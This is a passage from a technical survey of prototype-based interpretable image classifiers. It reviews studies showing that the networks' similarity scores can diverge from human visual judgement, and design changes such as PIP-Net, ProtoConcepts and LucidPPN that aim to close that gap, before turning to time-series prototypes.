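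In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much transformer-based networks depend on information from outside the regions they display. They encoded each region alone, with all other tokens removed, and measured how accurately the networks classified birds. Because a network may do badly only because it was never trained on isolated regions, they also retrained its last layers under the same restriction.

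| Network | Whole photograph (%) | Regions alone (%) | Regions alone, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |

ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT are prototype networks designed for transformers. ProtoViT's large drop in accuracy is partly due to how it chooses its regions, since its accuracy recovers to 44.8% with larger parts found by another method. Even so, retraining leaves all three networks at least 28 points short. In a second test, Tomczyk and colleagues filled each region with a uniform colour. All three networks still attributed more than 80% of the original evidence to the region, although that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

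IsoPartFormer divides the bird into six parts and encodes each one using only its own pixels. It also encodes pairs of parts and scores each pair separately, so a combination such as head and wing can affect the class score without changing either part's score. The class score is the exact sum of the part and pair scores. With a mid-sized encoder, the network identifies 90.7% of the birds, compared with 92.2% for the same model with unrestricted attention. The size of a part's contribution has a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with 0.17 in a transformer-based ProtoPNet.

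Context can still influence IsoPartFormer, because the network finds its parts using features that a transformer computed from the whole image. Pixels outside the head can therefore influence where the head's boundary falls, although they cannot affect how the network encodes what lies inside it.

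## Does the network's similarity agree with what looks alike to a person?

Even an exact outline shows only which two patches the network compared. The comparison explains a prediction only if a person can also see that the patches are alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that a *semantic gap* can prevent this, because patches that are close in latent space don't always look alike to a person, or the reverse.

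### The condition behind "this looks like that"

Hoffmann and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's explanations are interpretable only if the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. They start from how people use such comparisons. If a birdwatcher says that one wing looks like another, the remark helps only a listener who sees the same resemblance for the same reasons. Without that shared understanding, a ProtoPNet user would have to interpret the latent vectors directly.

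The condition makes two claims, which can fail separately:

- If the network gives two patches a high similarity, they look alike to a person. When this fails, the explanation shows a pair of patches that makes no visual sense.
- If two patches look alike to a person, the network gives them a high similarity. When this fails, a resemblance that a person would expect to count is missing. That is harder to notice, because users normally see only the strongest matches.

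The condition needs to be more precise. Similarity is a matter of degree, and Hoffmann and colleagues do not say how much is enough. A network and a person can also agree for different reasons. For example, the network might match two pairs of red, webbed feet by their colour while the person matches them by their webbing, and the two could then disagree about the next bird.

### A head prototype that matches a stomach

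To test the first claim, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 encoders. The networks identified 75.8%, 79.6% and 76.4% of the test birds. For each run, they took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matched it strongly in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. They then searched for small pixel changes that would move the match somewhere else, by maximising

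$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j)\in T} g_{ij}-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S} g_{ij},$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the prototype's similarity at grid position $(i,j)$, $S$ is the set of positions where it matched before, and $T$ is the set where it should match afterwards. This is the same kind of search that Sacha and colleagues used for their benchmark. It could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to see.

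In one example, the head prototype matched the bird's stomach with higher similarity than it had previously matched the head. The networks still predicted the correct species in all the examples shown, so a user who checked only the label would not have noticed the mismatch.

Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how often the search succeeds. For each of 200 correctly classified photographs, they tried to move each of the five strongest matches, and counted the photograph as a success if at least one match moved. They repeated the test after *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from photographs altered to mislead it.

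| Encoder | Training | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Photographs with a moved match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 75.8 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 56.3 | 34.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Standard | 79.6 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-34 | Adversarial | 58.8 | 27.0 |

Adversarial training cuts the success rate by about two thirds, but it also lowers accuracy by about 20 points, which few users would accept. The success rates are somewhat generous, because a match counts as moved if it lands on any other patch, even a neighbouring one that may still show the head. The table therefore shows that the matches are easy to move, but not how often they move somewhere absurd.

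The experiment also contradicts the second claim. The stomach looks the same to a person before and after the change, yet its similarity to the head prototype is very different.

### Photographs with and without compression

The second experiment uses ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. JPEG is a common image format that saves space by discarding detail, and strong compression leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all photographs of them to 20% quality, and left the photographs of the other 100 species unchanged. They then trained three more ProtoPNets on this mixture, with the same encoders as before.

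They then took test photographs from the compressed species and compared each prototype's similarity with and without compression. The two versions look almost identical, but in the published examples, the similarity of the best-matching prototype fell sharply when the network received the uncompressed version. Different prototypes also scored highest, so the explanation changed too.

The accuracy figures show how heavily the networks relied on compression:

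| Encoder | Test photographs compressed as in training (%) | No test photographs compressed (%) | No test photographs compressed, after the remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 | 76.3 |

Half of the species have identical photographs in both test sets, so the entire loss in accuracy comes from the other half. For ResNet-18, an overall loss of 35 points means a loss of about 71 points on the compressed species. If the network was initially about equally accurate on both halves, its accuracy on the compressed species fell from about 80% to about 9%. The compression traces let the network narrow its choice to 100 species, which probably also explains why it scored higher on the compressed test set than an ordinary ProtoPNet does on ordinary photographs.

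The explanations show a patch of one bird next to a similar patch of another, just as they would if compression played no part. Gautam and colleagues found much the same problem with yellow squares on stop signs, though the squares, unlike the effects of compression, are visible to a person.

The remedy in the last column is to give every training image a 50% chance of compression, so that the traces no longer identify a species. Hoffmann and colleagues write that their countermeasures reduce accuracy. Adversarial training does, but this remedy has little effect, changing accuracy on uncompressed photographs by between +0.6 and −1.9 points compared with the three ordinary ProtoPNets. It also makes the scores much less erratic, but does not eliminate the problem. The main difficulty is that someone has to suspect compression before they can correct for it.

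Hoffmann and colleagues accept that ProtoPNets usually give understandable explanations, and they describe their paper as a "call for caution". They consider the flaw minor for birds, because people easily spot a bad match, and more serious for medical images, where a network might rely on patterns that people don't recognise. They expect other kinds of noise, such as the speckle in ultrasound images, to cause similar problems, but they did not test this.

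### Naming birds from photographs of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, changed the prototypes instead of the photographs. They used ProtoViT, the transformer-based network in which each prototype consists of up to four small patches. The similarity is the sum of four cosine similarities, so a perfect match scores 4. ProtoViT normally projects its prototypes onto training photographs, as ProtoPNet does. Baniecki and Biecek took the replacements from other photographs instead, and tried this in two ways:

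- **Plain projection:** they assigned the new photographs to bird species at random and ran the usual projection step on them.
- **Matched substitution:** they searched all the new photographs for the patches closest to each trained prototype, put those in its place, and refitted the network.

They drew the replacements from 8,144 photographs of cars. As a control, they also used 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of birds that do not appear in the bird dataset, including penguins, vultures and storks. The table gives accuracy on the usual 200 species, averaged over five runs.

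| Encoder | Original birds (%) | Other birds, plain (%) | Other birds, matched (%) | Cars, plain (%) | Cars, matched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 68.6 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 82.7 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 85.7 |

The best network identifies 85.7% of the birds using prototypes that all come from cars. Baniecki and Biecek's own ProtoViT with bird prototypes reached 87.2%, so the swap lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. The drop was 2.5 points with DeiT-Small and 6.7 with DeiT-Tiny. Baniecki and Biecek compare the 85.7% with the 85.8% that *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024) reported for the original ProtoViT, which makes the drop look smaller than it was.

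With matched substitution, car prototypes do about as well as prototypes from other birds in the two larger networks. If the network depended on prototypes that look like parts of birds, penguins and storks should do clearly better than cars. The comparison isn't quite even, because there were four times as many car photographs to search for a close match. With plain projection, the birds do have a clear advantage, of between 6.6 and 9.0 points.

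Some of the matches make a kind of visual sense to a person. One prototype pairs black wings with black car doors, and the network matches the blue parts of a lazuli bunting, a small songbird, with blue parts of cars. In another case, a bird's eye matches a headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Baniecki and Biecek warn against reading too much into such pairs, because a viewer who looks for a resemblance will usually find one.

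Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything to a person. They swapped the prototypes deliberately, with full access to the model, so the result doesn't show how well ordinary bird prototypes match what people see. PIP-Net has no projection step, so this swap does not apply to it. Baniecki and Biecek also show that tampering with a network's training can produce wrong predictions with plausible explanations.

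### A clear zero with the wrong weight

*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) extends the network of Li and colleagues, which uses a decoder to display its prototypes, by stacking four layers of prototypes. Each layer after the first takes as input the distances calculated by the layer before it. The experiments used handwritten digits.

The stacked network identified 98.05% of the digits. Prototypes in the first layer decoded to clear digits, and those in the second decoded to rough outlines. The prototypes in the third and fourth layers were almost indistinguishable from one another, although the last layer determines the prediction.

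García-Cuesta and colleagues then copied the last layer's prototypes into a network with a single prototype layer, froze them, and trained the rest of the network. Its accuracy was about the same. Frozen prototypes made of random numbers also gave comparable accuracy and sharp pictures. The numbers in a prototype therefore have little meaning of their own, because the encoder and decoder can learn to arrange the digits around almost any set of fixed points.

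This may help explain the car result. ProtoViT's last layer receives a list of similarities to 2,000 fixed points. Such a list can identify a bird even if the points have nothing to do with birds, much as Moschella and colleagues could describe a word by its similarities to 300 others. However, the Madrid encoder learned with the random prototypes in place, while ProtoViT's encoder first learned with bird prototypes.

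In the last Madrid experiment, a network with one layer of four prototypes separated zeros from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One prototype decoded to a clear 0, but when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted that prototype's weights to percentages, 66% went to "others" and only 34% to "zero".

The network's similarity matched visual similarity in this case. The 12 test images closest to the prototype in latent space were all well-formed zeros, and the network classified them all correctly. The paper describes a conflict between visual similarity and the network's internal representation, but the mismatch is in the last layer, between the prototype and the class it supports.

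This network adds up weighted distances, so a prototype contributes almost nothing to the score of an image right next to it, and its weights matter more for distant images. The 66% is therefore not a vote for "zero". A split of 66 to 34 corresponds to a difference of about 0.66 between the two weights, so at a squared distance of 1 the prototype shifts the scores by about 0.66 points towards "zero". That is the wrong direction for a digit that looks unlike a zero, but the other three prototypes can easily outweigh it.

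The July 2025 preprint of *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* called the problem "inherent to the architecture itself". The published version calls it only "potentially intrinsic", which better suits evidence from one dataset of digits. ProtoPNet guards against such a mismatch by starting with a positive weight between each prototype and its own species. But Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* that refitting the last layer can turn some of these weights negative, so that a close match counts against the species the prototype came from.

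### Do these failures occur in ordinary use?

One defence of prototype networks is that nobody deliberately adds misleading noise to a birdwatcher's photos. This is a good answer to the stomach experiment, which shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. It also answers the car experiment if the concern is accidental failure, because normal training would never take bird prototypes from cars. The defence is weaker against the compression experiment. Datasets are rarely split so neatly by species, but hospitals do use different scanners and file formats, and some treat more severe cases than others, so image format and severity could be linked by accident.

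For each prototype, Huang and colleagues took all the ordinary test photographs of its species, drew a fixed-size box around the best match in each, and recorded which labelled body parts fell inside. They call a prototype consistent if the same part, such as the beak, falls inside the box in a large enough share of the photographs. The *consistency score* is the percentage of prototypes that are consistent. The *stability score* is the percentage of cases in which the box still contains exactly the same parts after they add random noise or noise designed to move the match.

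Huang and colleagues conclude from these scores that the part-prototype networks of the time were not sufficiently interpretable. Part of their evidence, the consistency score, comes from unaltered photographs. They also found that more accurate networks tend to score higher on both measures.

These scores measure something slightly different from visual resemblance. A prototype for yellow feathers might match the throat in one photograph and the belly in another, and it would count as inconsistent even though the patches looked alike. A prototype that always marks the head would pass even if the heads looked quite different. Some of the inconsistency may also come from how the boxes are drawn, which relies on enlarging the grid of similarities.

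In *Engram Memory Network*, Kim and Ha (2026) tested ordinary use in another way. They combined 100 classes of small photographs into 20 broad groups of five and trained several prototype networks using only the group labels, so pines and oaks, for example, were both labeled "trees". They then checked whether a network given a photograph of a pine would choose a pine as its closest prototype.

| Network | Closest prototype from the same class (%) |
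|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.3 |
| ProtoViT | 15.9 |
| ProtoPFormer | 19.5 |
| Engram Memory Network | 39.9 |

Kim and Ha give the chance level as 1%. Picking a random prototype from the correct group would score 20%, which is a more useful comparison, and none of the three older networks exceeds it. This fits a network that is trained to tell trees from fish but not to place pines closer to pines than to oaks. If so, the displayed prototype shows the right kind of object but not one that particularly resembles the input.

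The evidence is weak, though. It uses class labels in place of human judgement, and Kim and Ha's ProtoPNet may have been badly trained, since it identified only 22.4% of the birds in a separate test, far below the usual 75% to 80%.

### Do all deep networks have this problem?

Another defence is that small changes mislead every kind of deep network, so it is unfair to single out prototypes. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) provide good evidence for the first claim in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. They trained one encoder and attached three final stages to it: an ordinary linear layer, a support vector machine (an older method that looks for the widest gap between classes) and a set of prototypes. On handwritten digits, strong attacks reduced the accuracy of all three to almost zero.

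Their explanation places the fault in the encoder. Suppose a network chooses the class of the nearest prototype, and let $d^+$ be an image's latent distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and $d^-$ its distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The prediction cannot change as long as the image's latent vector moves by less than

$$\frac{d^- - d^+}{2}.$$

With distances $d^+ = 1$ and $d^- = 3$, the vector can safely move by up to 1. This bound doesn't apply to the pixels, because an unrestricted encoder may turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large one in latent space. If the encoder never magnifies a change by more than a factor $L$, the image can safely change by up to $(d^- - d^+)/(2L)$, which is 0.02 when $L = 50$.

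Khan and colleagues added a penalty during training to discourage such magnification. The resulting network with prototypes kept about 52.9% accuracy on digits under an attack that could change each pixel by a fifth of its range. They checked the limit only on random samples of noise, so this measured result is not a guarantee.

A limit on magnification also helps with only half of the condition. It keeps images with nearly identical pixels close together in latent space, but it does not keep different-looking images apart. Khan and colleagues point out that the most stable encoder gives every image the same vector. With that encoder, a head prototype would perfectly match every image of a stomach.

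So prototypes are probably not the cause of the fragility. This is a fair answer to the claim that ProtoPNet is less robust than an ordinary network, but it does not make the explanations reliable. Users of ProtoPNet, unlike users of an ordinary classifier, have to trust that two patches look alike. In the stomach experiment, the explanation failed even though the predicted label stayed the same. This defence also does not apply to the car experiment, which needs no small changes to the input.

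### Would anyone notice?

The remaining defence is that a user would notice a car door among the bird wings. This is surely right for whole photographs of cars, and Hoffmann and colleagues make a similar point about bad matches on birds. Baniecki and Biecek reply that the swap might be hard to notice when the user sees only small patches. They did not test this on people, and no one tested the defence either.

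Their control condition is harder to dismiss. With matched substitution from birds outside the dataset, the best network still identifies 85.6% of the species. Few users would realise that a patch of dark feathers came from a vulture rather than from one of the 200 species on the list. The pictures also look right in the compression experiment, where every prototype is a real patch from the right species, and in the Madrid experiment, where the zero looks as a zero should. In those two cases, only a test of the network or a look at its weights reveals the problem.

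## Which changes to the design make prototypes easier to inspect?

Tests on a trained network can show where its similarity scores don't match what people see. Several later networks are designed to prevent this mismatch, either by changing how training shapes the latent space or by changing what each prototype is based on.

### Training two views of a patch to agree

Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, attribute the semantic gap to ProtoPNet's training, which assumes that images of the same class contain the same parts. Their example uses cartoons of two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. ProtoPNet's cluster cost is low when every happy picture has a patch close to some "happy" prototype. One prototype is enough for this if the encoder gives suns and dogs similar vectors. The network would then classify every picture correctly,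 even though its prototype matches two things that don't look alike.

PIP-Net therefore starts learning its prototypes without class labels. As *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) explains, it has no separate layer of prototype vectors. Each prototype is one of the numbers in a latent patch, which has 768 of them with a ConvNeXt encoder. A softmax makes the numbers at each position add up to 1, so each acts as the probability that the patch belongs to that prototype. The first training stage makes two altered copies of a photograph, using alterations that leave the copies similar to a person, and minimises

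$$L_A=-\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\log\big(z'_{h,w}\cdot z''_{h,w}\big),$$

where $z'$ and $z''$ are the encodings of the same patch in the two copies and $H\times W$ is the size of the grid. A patch adds nothing to this loss if both copies assign it entirely to the same prototype. If both copies split it evenly between two prototypes, the dot product is 0.5 and the patch contributes 0.69. If one copy gives the two prototypes 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, it contributes 1.71. Training therefore favours assignments that are clear as well as consistent.

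The network could also bring this loss to zero by assigning every patch of every photograph to one prototype. A second loss prevents that:

$$L_T=-\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\log\Big(\tanh\Big(\sum_b p_{b,d}\Big)+\varepsilon\Big),$$

where $D$ is the number of prototypes and $p_{b,d}$ is the highest probability of prototype $d$ anywhere in photograph $b$ of the current training batch. Raising a prototype's total from 0.1 to 1 lowers its term from 2.3 to 0.27, but raising it from 5 to 50 changes almost nothing. Every prototype thus has to appear somewhere in the batch, while a common one such as sky can appear often.

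The second stage adds the species labels and learns the weights from prototypes to classes, none of which can be negative. An ordinary softmax would leave many unnecessary weights in place. With class scores of 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, it already gives the second class 98%, so training gains little by lowering the other two scores. PIP-Net instead applies softmax to $\log(s^2+1)$, where $s$ is the class score, which works out as

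$$p_k=\frac{s_k^2+1}{\sum_j (s_j^2+1)}.$$

The second class now gets only 85%, and training continues to remove weights that support the others.

After training, PIP-Net drops the softmax and outputs the unnormalized sum for each class. A photograph of a teapot can then score near zero for every class, whereas ProtoPNet's percentages would still add up to 100. Nauta and colleagues tested this with a network trained on cat and dog breeds. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the cat and dog photographs, the network accepted 12.9% of bird photographs and 0.9% of car photographs.

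PIP-Net classifies birds with 84.3% accuracy, and a typical explanation contains ten prototypes, four of which support the predicted species. To check whether each prototype represents one thing, Nauta and colleagues took its ten best-matching patches and measured how often they contained the same labelled body part, a measure they call *purity*.

| Network | Encoder | Purity on test photographs (%) |
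|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | ResNet | 14 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet | 36 |
| ProtoPShare | ResNet | 43 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet | 46 |
| PIP-Net, first stage only | ResNet | 29 |
| PIP-Net | ResNet | 65 |
| PIP-Net, first stage only | ConvNeXt | 60 |
| PIP-Net | ConvNeXt | 93 |

PIP-Net's best prototype purity is 47 points above ProtoPNet's, but 28 of those points come from changing the encoder. Some of the remaining 19 may come from a finer grid, since PIP-Net with a ResNet encoder has 28 by 28 positions and ProtoPNet usually has 7 by 7. With the same encoder, PIP-Net's first training stage alone produces prototypes that are less pure than ProtoPNet's, so training for agreement between two copies of an image is not enough by itself.

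The alignment loss also addresses only half of the semantic gap. It compares two copies of the same patch, which discourages the network from treating patches that look alike as different, but it doesn't penalize putting patches that look different, such as a sun and a dog, in the same prototype. PIP-Net is less likely to make that mistake mainly because its first training stage doesn't use class labels, which could lead the network to group the two.

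*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users still often find PIP-Net's prototypes conceptually unclear. PIP-Net was also less accurate than an ordinary ConvNeXt on a set of 158 everyday classes, identifying 85% of the images compared with 91%. It records only whether a prototype is present, so it could not use the number of wheels to tell a unicycle from a bicycle. Because its training removes the need for projection, a prototype's exact value does not come from any single training patch.

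### Several photographs for one prototype

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, keep ProtoPNet's distances but replace each prototype point with a ball in latent space. Their method, ProtoConcepts, caps the similarity at the edge of the ball:

$$s=\min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $d^2$ is the squared distance from a latent patch to the centre and $r$ is a learned size. All patches with $d^2\le r$ receive the same score. If $r$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, patches at squared distances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 all score 2.40, whereas ProtoPNet would give them 2.40, 4.61 and 6.81. Every training patch inside the ball is therefore an equally accurate picture of the prototype, and projection becomes unnecessary. In exchange, a near-perfect match no longer counts for more than a fairly good one.

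The balls are useful only if they contain training patches. ProtoPNet's cluster cost pulls just one prototype towards each photograph, so Ma and colleagues extend it to the $k$ nearest prototypes of the correct class. They also penalise $r^2$ to keep the balls small. For ProtoPNet they set $k$ to 10. Each species has ten prototypes, so this pulls all ten towards every photograph of the species, which could make prototype collapse worse.

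The starting size of the balls also matters. In a version of ProtoPool with a starting size of 4.0, only 61 of the 202 balls contained training patches after training, and accuracy fell to 81.5% when Ma and colleagues removed the empty ones. With a starting size of 4.5, 188 balls remained and accuracy was 85.2%. Larger balls contain more patches, but those patches may have less in common. With suitable settings, the method loses little accuracy. In nine comparisons on birds, its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points below the original network's to 1.2 points above.

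The prototypes for a male ruby-throated hummingbird show how extra pictures can help. ProtoPNet's prototype shows a red throat, and a user would probably assume that the red matters. The patches in the corresponding ProtoConcepts ball include both red and grey throats, but they share a grey head and the transition from the head to the body. The two prototypes come from separately trained networks, so the red may have mattered in ProtoPNet, but a user could not tell from a single patch.

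Ma and colleagues also showed online workers the explanations for a network's two highest-scoring species, without the scores, and asked which species the network had chosen. Workers answered correctly 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, which is no better than guessing. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to work out what the patches have in common.

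### Separate scores for shape and colour

Pach and colleagues designed LucidPPN to separate colour from the other features before the network makes any comparison. One branch receives a greyscale photograph and scores its shape and texture. The other receives the photograph shrunk to the size of the latent grid and processes each cell separately, so it has colours to work with but no outlines. Both branches produce similarities between 0 and 1. With $K$ parts per class, the score for class $m$ is

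$$v_m=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{h,w}\big(z^{S}_{k,m,h,w}\; z^{C}_{k,m,h,w}\big),$$

where $z^S$ is the similarity in shape and texture and $z^C$ is the similarity in colour. Suppose a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for colour. The product is 0.18, and the user can see that colour is responsible for the low score.

LucidPPN displays each prototype as a row of grey patches, a bar of matching colours and a row of colour patches. Its prototypes follow the same order in every class, so a user can compare, for example, the heads of two species. The order comes from PDiscoNet, a separate network that learns from class labels alone to divide objects into parts.

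Pach and colleagues tested how much each network depends on colour by shifting the hues of the bird photographs while keeping their brightness constant.

| Network | Accuracy on original photographs (%) | Accuracy after the hue change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9 | 53.0 |
| LucidPPN, greyscale branch only | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| LucidPPN | 81.9 | 71.7 |

The greyscale branch could not lose any points, because its input did not change. PIP-Net's loss of 31 points shows that it depends heavily on colour, but its explanations consist of ordinary patches that do not reveal this. A prototype with high purity can still depend on colour, since it can match the same body part every time because of that part's colour.

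Colour raises LucidPPN's accuracy by only 1.6 points on the original photographs, but the wrong colours lower it by 10 points. Much of this difference probably arises because LucidPPN multiplies the colour and shape similarities, so a low colour similarity can cancel an excellent match in shape. Colour makes no difference to accuracy on cars, as expected, since the same model comes in many colours.

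The separation is incomplete because shape and texture still share one score, and because a greyscale image preserves brightness, so the first branch can distinguish a black wing from a white one. LucidPPN is less accurate than PIP-Net on birds (81.5% against 84.3%) but more accurate on cars (91.6% against 88.2%). These results use 12 prototypes per class, or 2,400 for the birds. In *OPAL*'s comparison of prototype networks, only LucidPPN relies on an external model.

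Pach and colleagues ran a study similar to the one on ProtoConcepts, with 30 online workers per method. The workers identified the network's choice 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net. LucidPPN's explanations also included a diagram of the bird, so the colour scores may not account for the whole difference. Both networks had classified every test photograph correctly, so a worker could also identify the network's choice by recognising the species, without understanding the network.

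### Adding names

Naming a feature is a more direct way to say what it means. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict concepts chosen by people, such as "yellow belly", and then predict the class from those concepts. A user can read the predicted concepts, correct one that is wrong, and let the network recalculate the class. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones at identifying birds and grading osteoarthritis.

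Designs that rely on attribute labels need far more labels than ProtoPNet. The CUB bird photographs have about 3.7 million yes-or-no attribute labels. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) notes that a single annotator labelled each photograph. Most research therefore uses a processed version with 112 of the 312 attributes, in which a majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same labels.

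The vote removes individual errors, but it also gives a belly-colour label to a bird photographed from behind. The processed labels contain no information beyond the species, so a network could learn to predict all 112 attributes by recognising the species from its head. Its "yellow belly" concept would then depend little on the belly in the image.

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection more generally. Even with human labels, a concept may depend on the background or another correlated feature, and users can't check this from its name. Unlike a ProtoPNet prototype, which is shown as an unnamed picture, such a concept has only a name.

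### Making the picture part of the calculation

A Prototype-Grounded Concept Model gives each prototype its own list of concepts. A segmentation model first cuts the image into parts, and the network encodes each part with everything else blacked out. It then compares the part with the prototypes and averages their concept lists, giving more weight to prototypes that are more similar to the part. The class prediction depends only on which concepts are present. A table shows every prototype next to its concepts, such as a picture of a small metal sphere beside the words "small, cyan, sphere, metal", so a user can check whether the words fit the pictures.

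The pictures also have a closer connection to the prototypes than those in Li and colleagues' network, where replacing the decoder would change every picture but no prediction. Colamonaco and colleagues decode each prototype $e_j$ into a picture and encode the picture again:

$$e_j'=f_{\text{enc}}\big(f_{\text{image}}(e_j)\big).$$

The network uses $e_j'$ for its comparisons, so anything missing from the picture cannot affect them. Halfway through training, the method replaces each decoded picture with the nearest part of a real image, which keeps the pictures realistic. The encoder keeps learning and recalculates the prototypes from these fixed pictures.

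Everything in the prototype is guaranteed to come from the picture, but the encoder can still ignore something the picture shows, as it can with ProtoPNet's projection. The user can at least see from the concept list which visible features the prototype is supposed to represent.

The best evidence that the table helps comes from a test with deliberate errors. Colamonaco and colleagues took coloured handwritten digits and relabelled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some of the resulting prototypes showed one digit but carried the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Inspecting the prototypes exposed real faults, but wrong labels are much easier to spot on images of digits than on images of sparrows.

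On birds, the model's accuracy is 63.4%, close to the 63.6% of a concept bottleneck model and the 64.5% of an ordinary network in the same experiment. But this test omits most of what makes the design inspectable. The model treats the whole photograph as one part, and its inputs are vectors from another network already trained on the species and concepts, so the decoder reconstructs vectors instead of pictures. On celebrity faces, where the model uses image parts, it predicts concepts with 78.5% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for the concept bottleneck model.

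The method needs concept labels as well as a segmentation model. Colamonaco and colleagues suggest that vision-language models could supply the labels, but users would then have to trust those models to label concepts such as "blond hair" correctly.

### Prototypes without training examples

*Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) uses prototypes inside a language model without tying them to training cases. Each layer has 32 prototypes, which are ordinary learned vectors. Every word or word fragment passes information into channels according to its similarity to the prototypes, and later words retrieve it in much the same way. To find out what a prototype represents, Yordanov and colleagues collect the ten passages that activate it most and use another language model, GPT-5.1, to name their main theme and rate how distinct it is. The average rating is 6.5 out of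 10, against 5.9 for features that a separate network extracted from a conventional language model. However, the ten passages still contain almost four unrelated themes on average. Yordanov and colleagues also test how disrupting individual prototypes affects the predicted words. Disrupting one that seemed to represent women lowered the probability of the word "women" by up to 16.6%, while disrupting a neutral one had little effect. The labels are post hoc explanations, and Yordanov and colleagues warn against treating them as ground truth. The model also predicts text less well than a conventional transformer with the same basic dimensions, with a perplexity of 29.5 against 25.8 (lower is better).

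### Which repairs make the comparison readable?

ProtoConcepts caps the similarity between two latent vectors but doesn't make that similarity easier to interpret, so it helps mainly by providing a better set of pictures. PixPNet and training with masks mark the relevant region more accurately, but they don't explain the similarity either. PIP-Net changes how the encoder groups patches, and its higher purity suggests that its matches are easier to predict. Users still have to infer a prototype's meaning from examples, however, and Elhadri and colleagues find that both ProtoConcepts and PIP-Net lack explicit semantics.

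Naming the concepts makes the steps after the similarity comparison readable. A Prototype-Grounded Concept Model can show that part of a face resembles a prototype labelled "blond hair", but not what made the two vectors similar. Words can also describe the similarity score. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, sort each prototype's similarities to the training patches into low, medium and high. A doctor can then see whether a score is high for that particular prototype, which is not clear from the number alone. They still display the prototype as its nearest training patch, so the doctor has to guess which features of the tissue matched.

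LucidPPN's colour branch comes closest to a comparison that people can inspect. Its input at each position is a single colour, described by three numbers, so anyone can try a wide range of colours and record which ones match a prototype. Pach and colleagues did this with 125 evenly spaced colours to measure how selective the branch is. The greyscale branch takes a whole photograph as input, so no list of test images could cover its behaviour in the same way.

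## How do time-series networks show a prototype as a trajectory?

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as the voltage of a heartbeat or the position of a moving hand. It is easier to display than a photograph because any stretch of it is only a curve, and the user can see how high, steep and long the curve is. With a patch of a bird photograph, the user has to guess which of its colour, shape and texture a prototype matched. A time series also contains far fewer numbers. Seven seconds of hand movement can be 45 positions with two coordinates each, or 90 numbers, whereas a photograph has about 150,000.

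The prototype is still a latent vector, so showing it as a trajectory means converting it back into a signal. This is simplest when the encoder preserves the order of time. Suppose it converts a series of 45 steps into 45 latent vectors, one per step, and a prototype comes from vectors 11 to 32 of a training series. The prototype can then be shown by plotting steps 11 to 32 of that series. Two networks from 2019 use other methods. One draws its prototypes with a decoder, and the other displays training sequences.

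### Decoding heartbeats

In *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, Gee, Garcia-Olano and colleagues (2019) applied Li and colleagues' network, including its decoder, to recordings of premature babies. One task was to detect bradycardia, a slowing of the heart that can damage organs. They cut the heart recordings into 15-second segments and sorted them into three classes: over 100 beats per minute, 80 to 100, and under 80.

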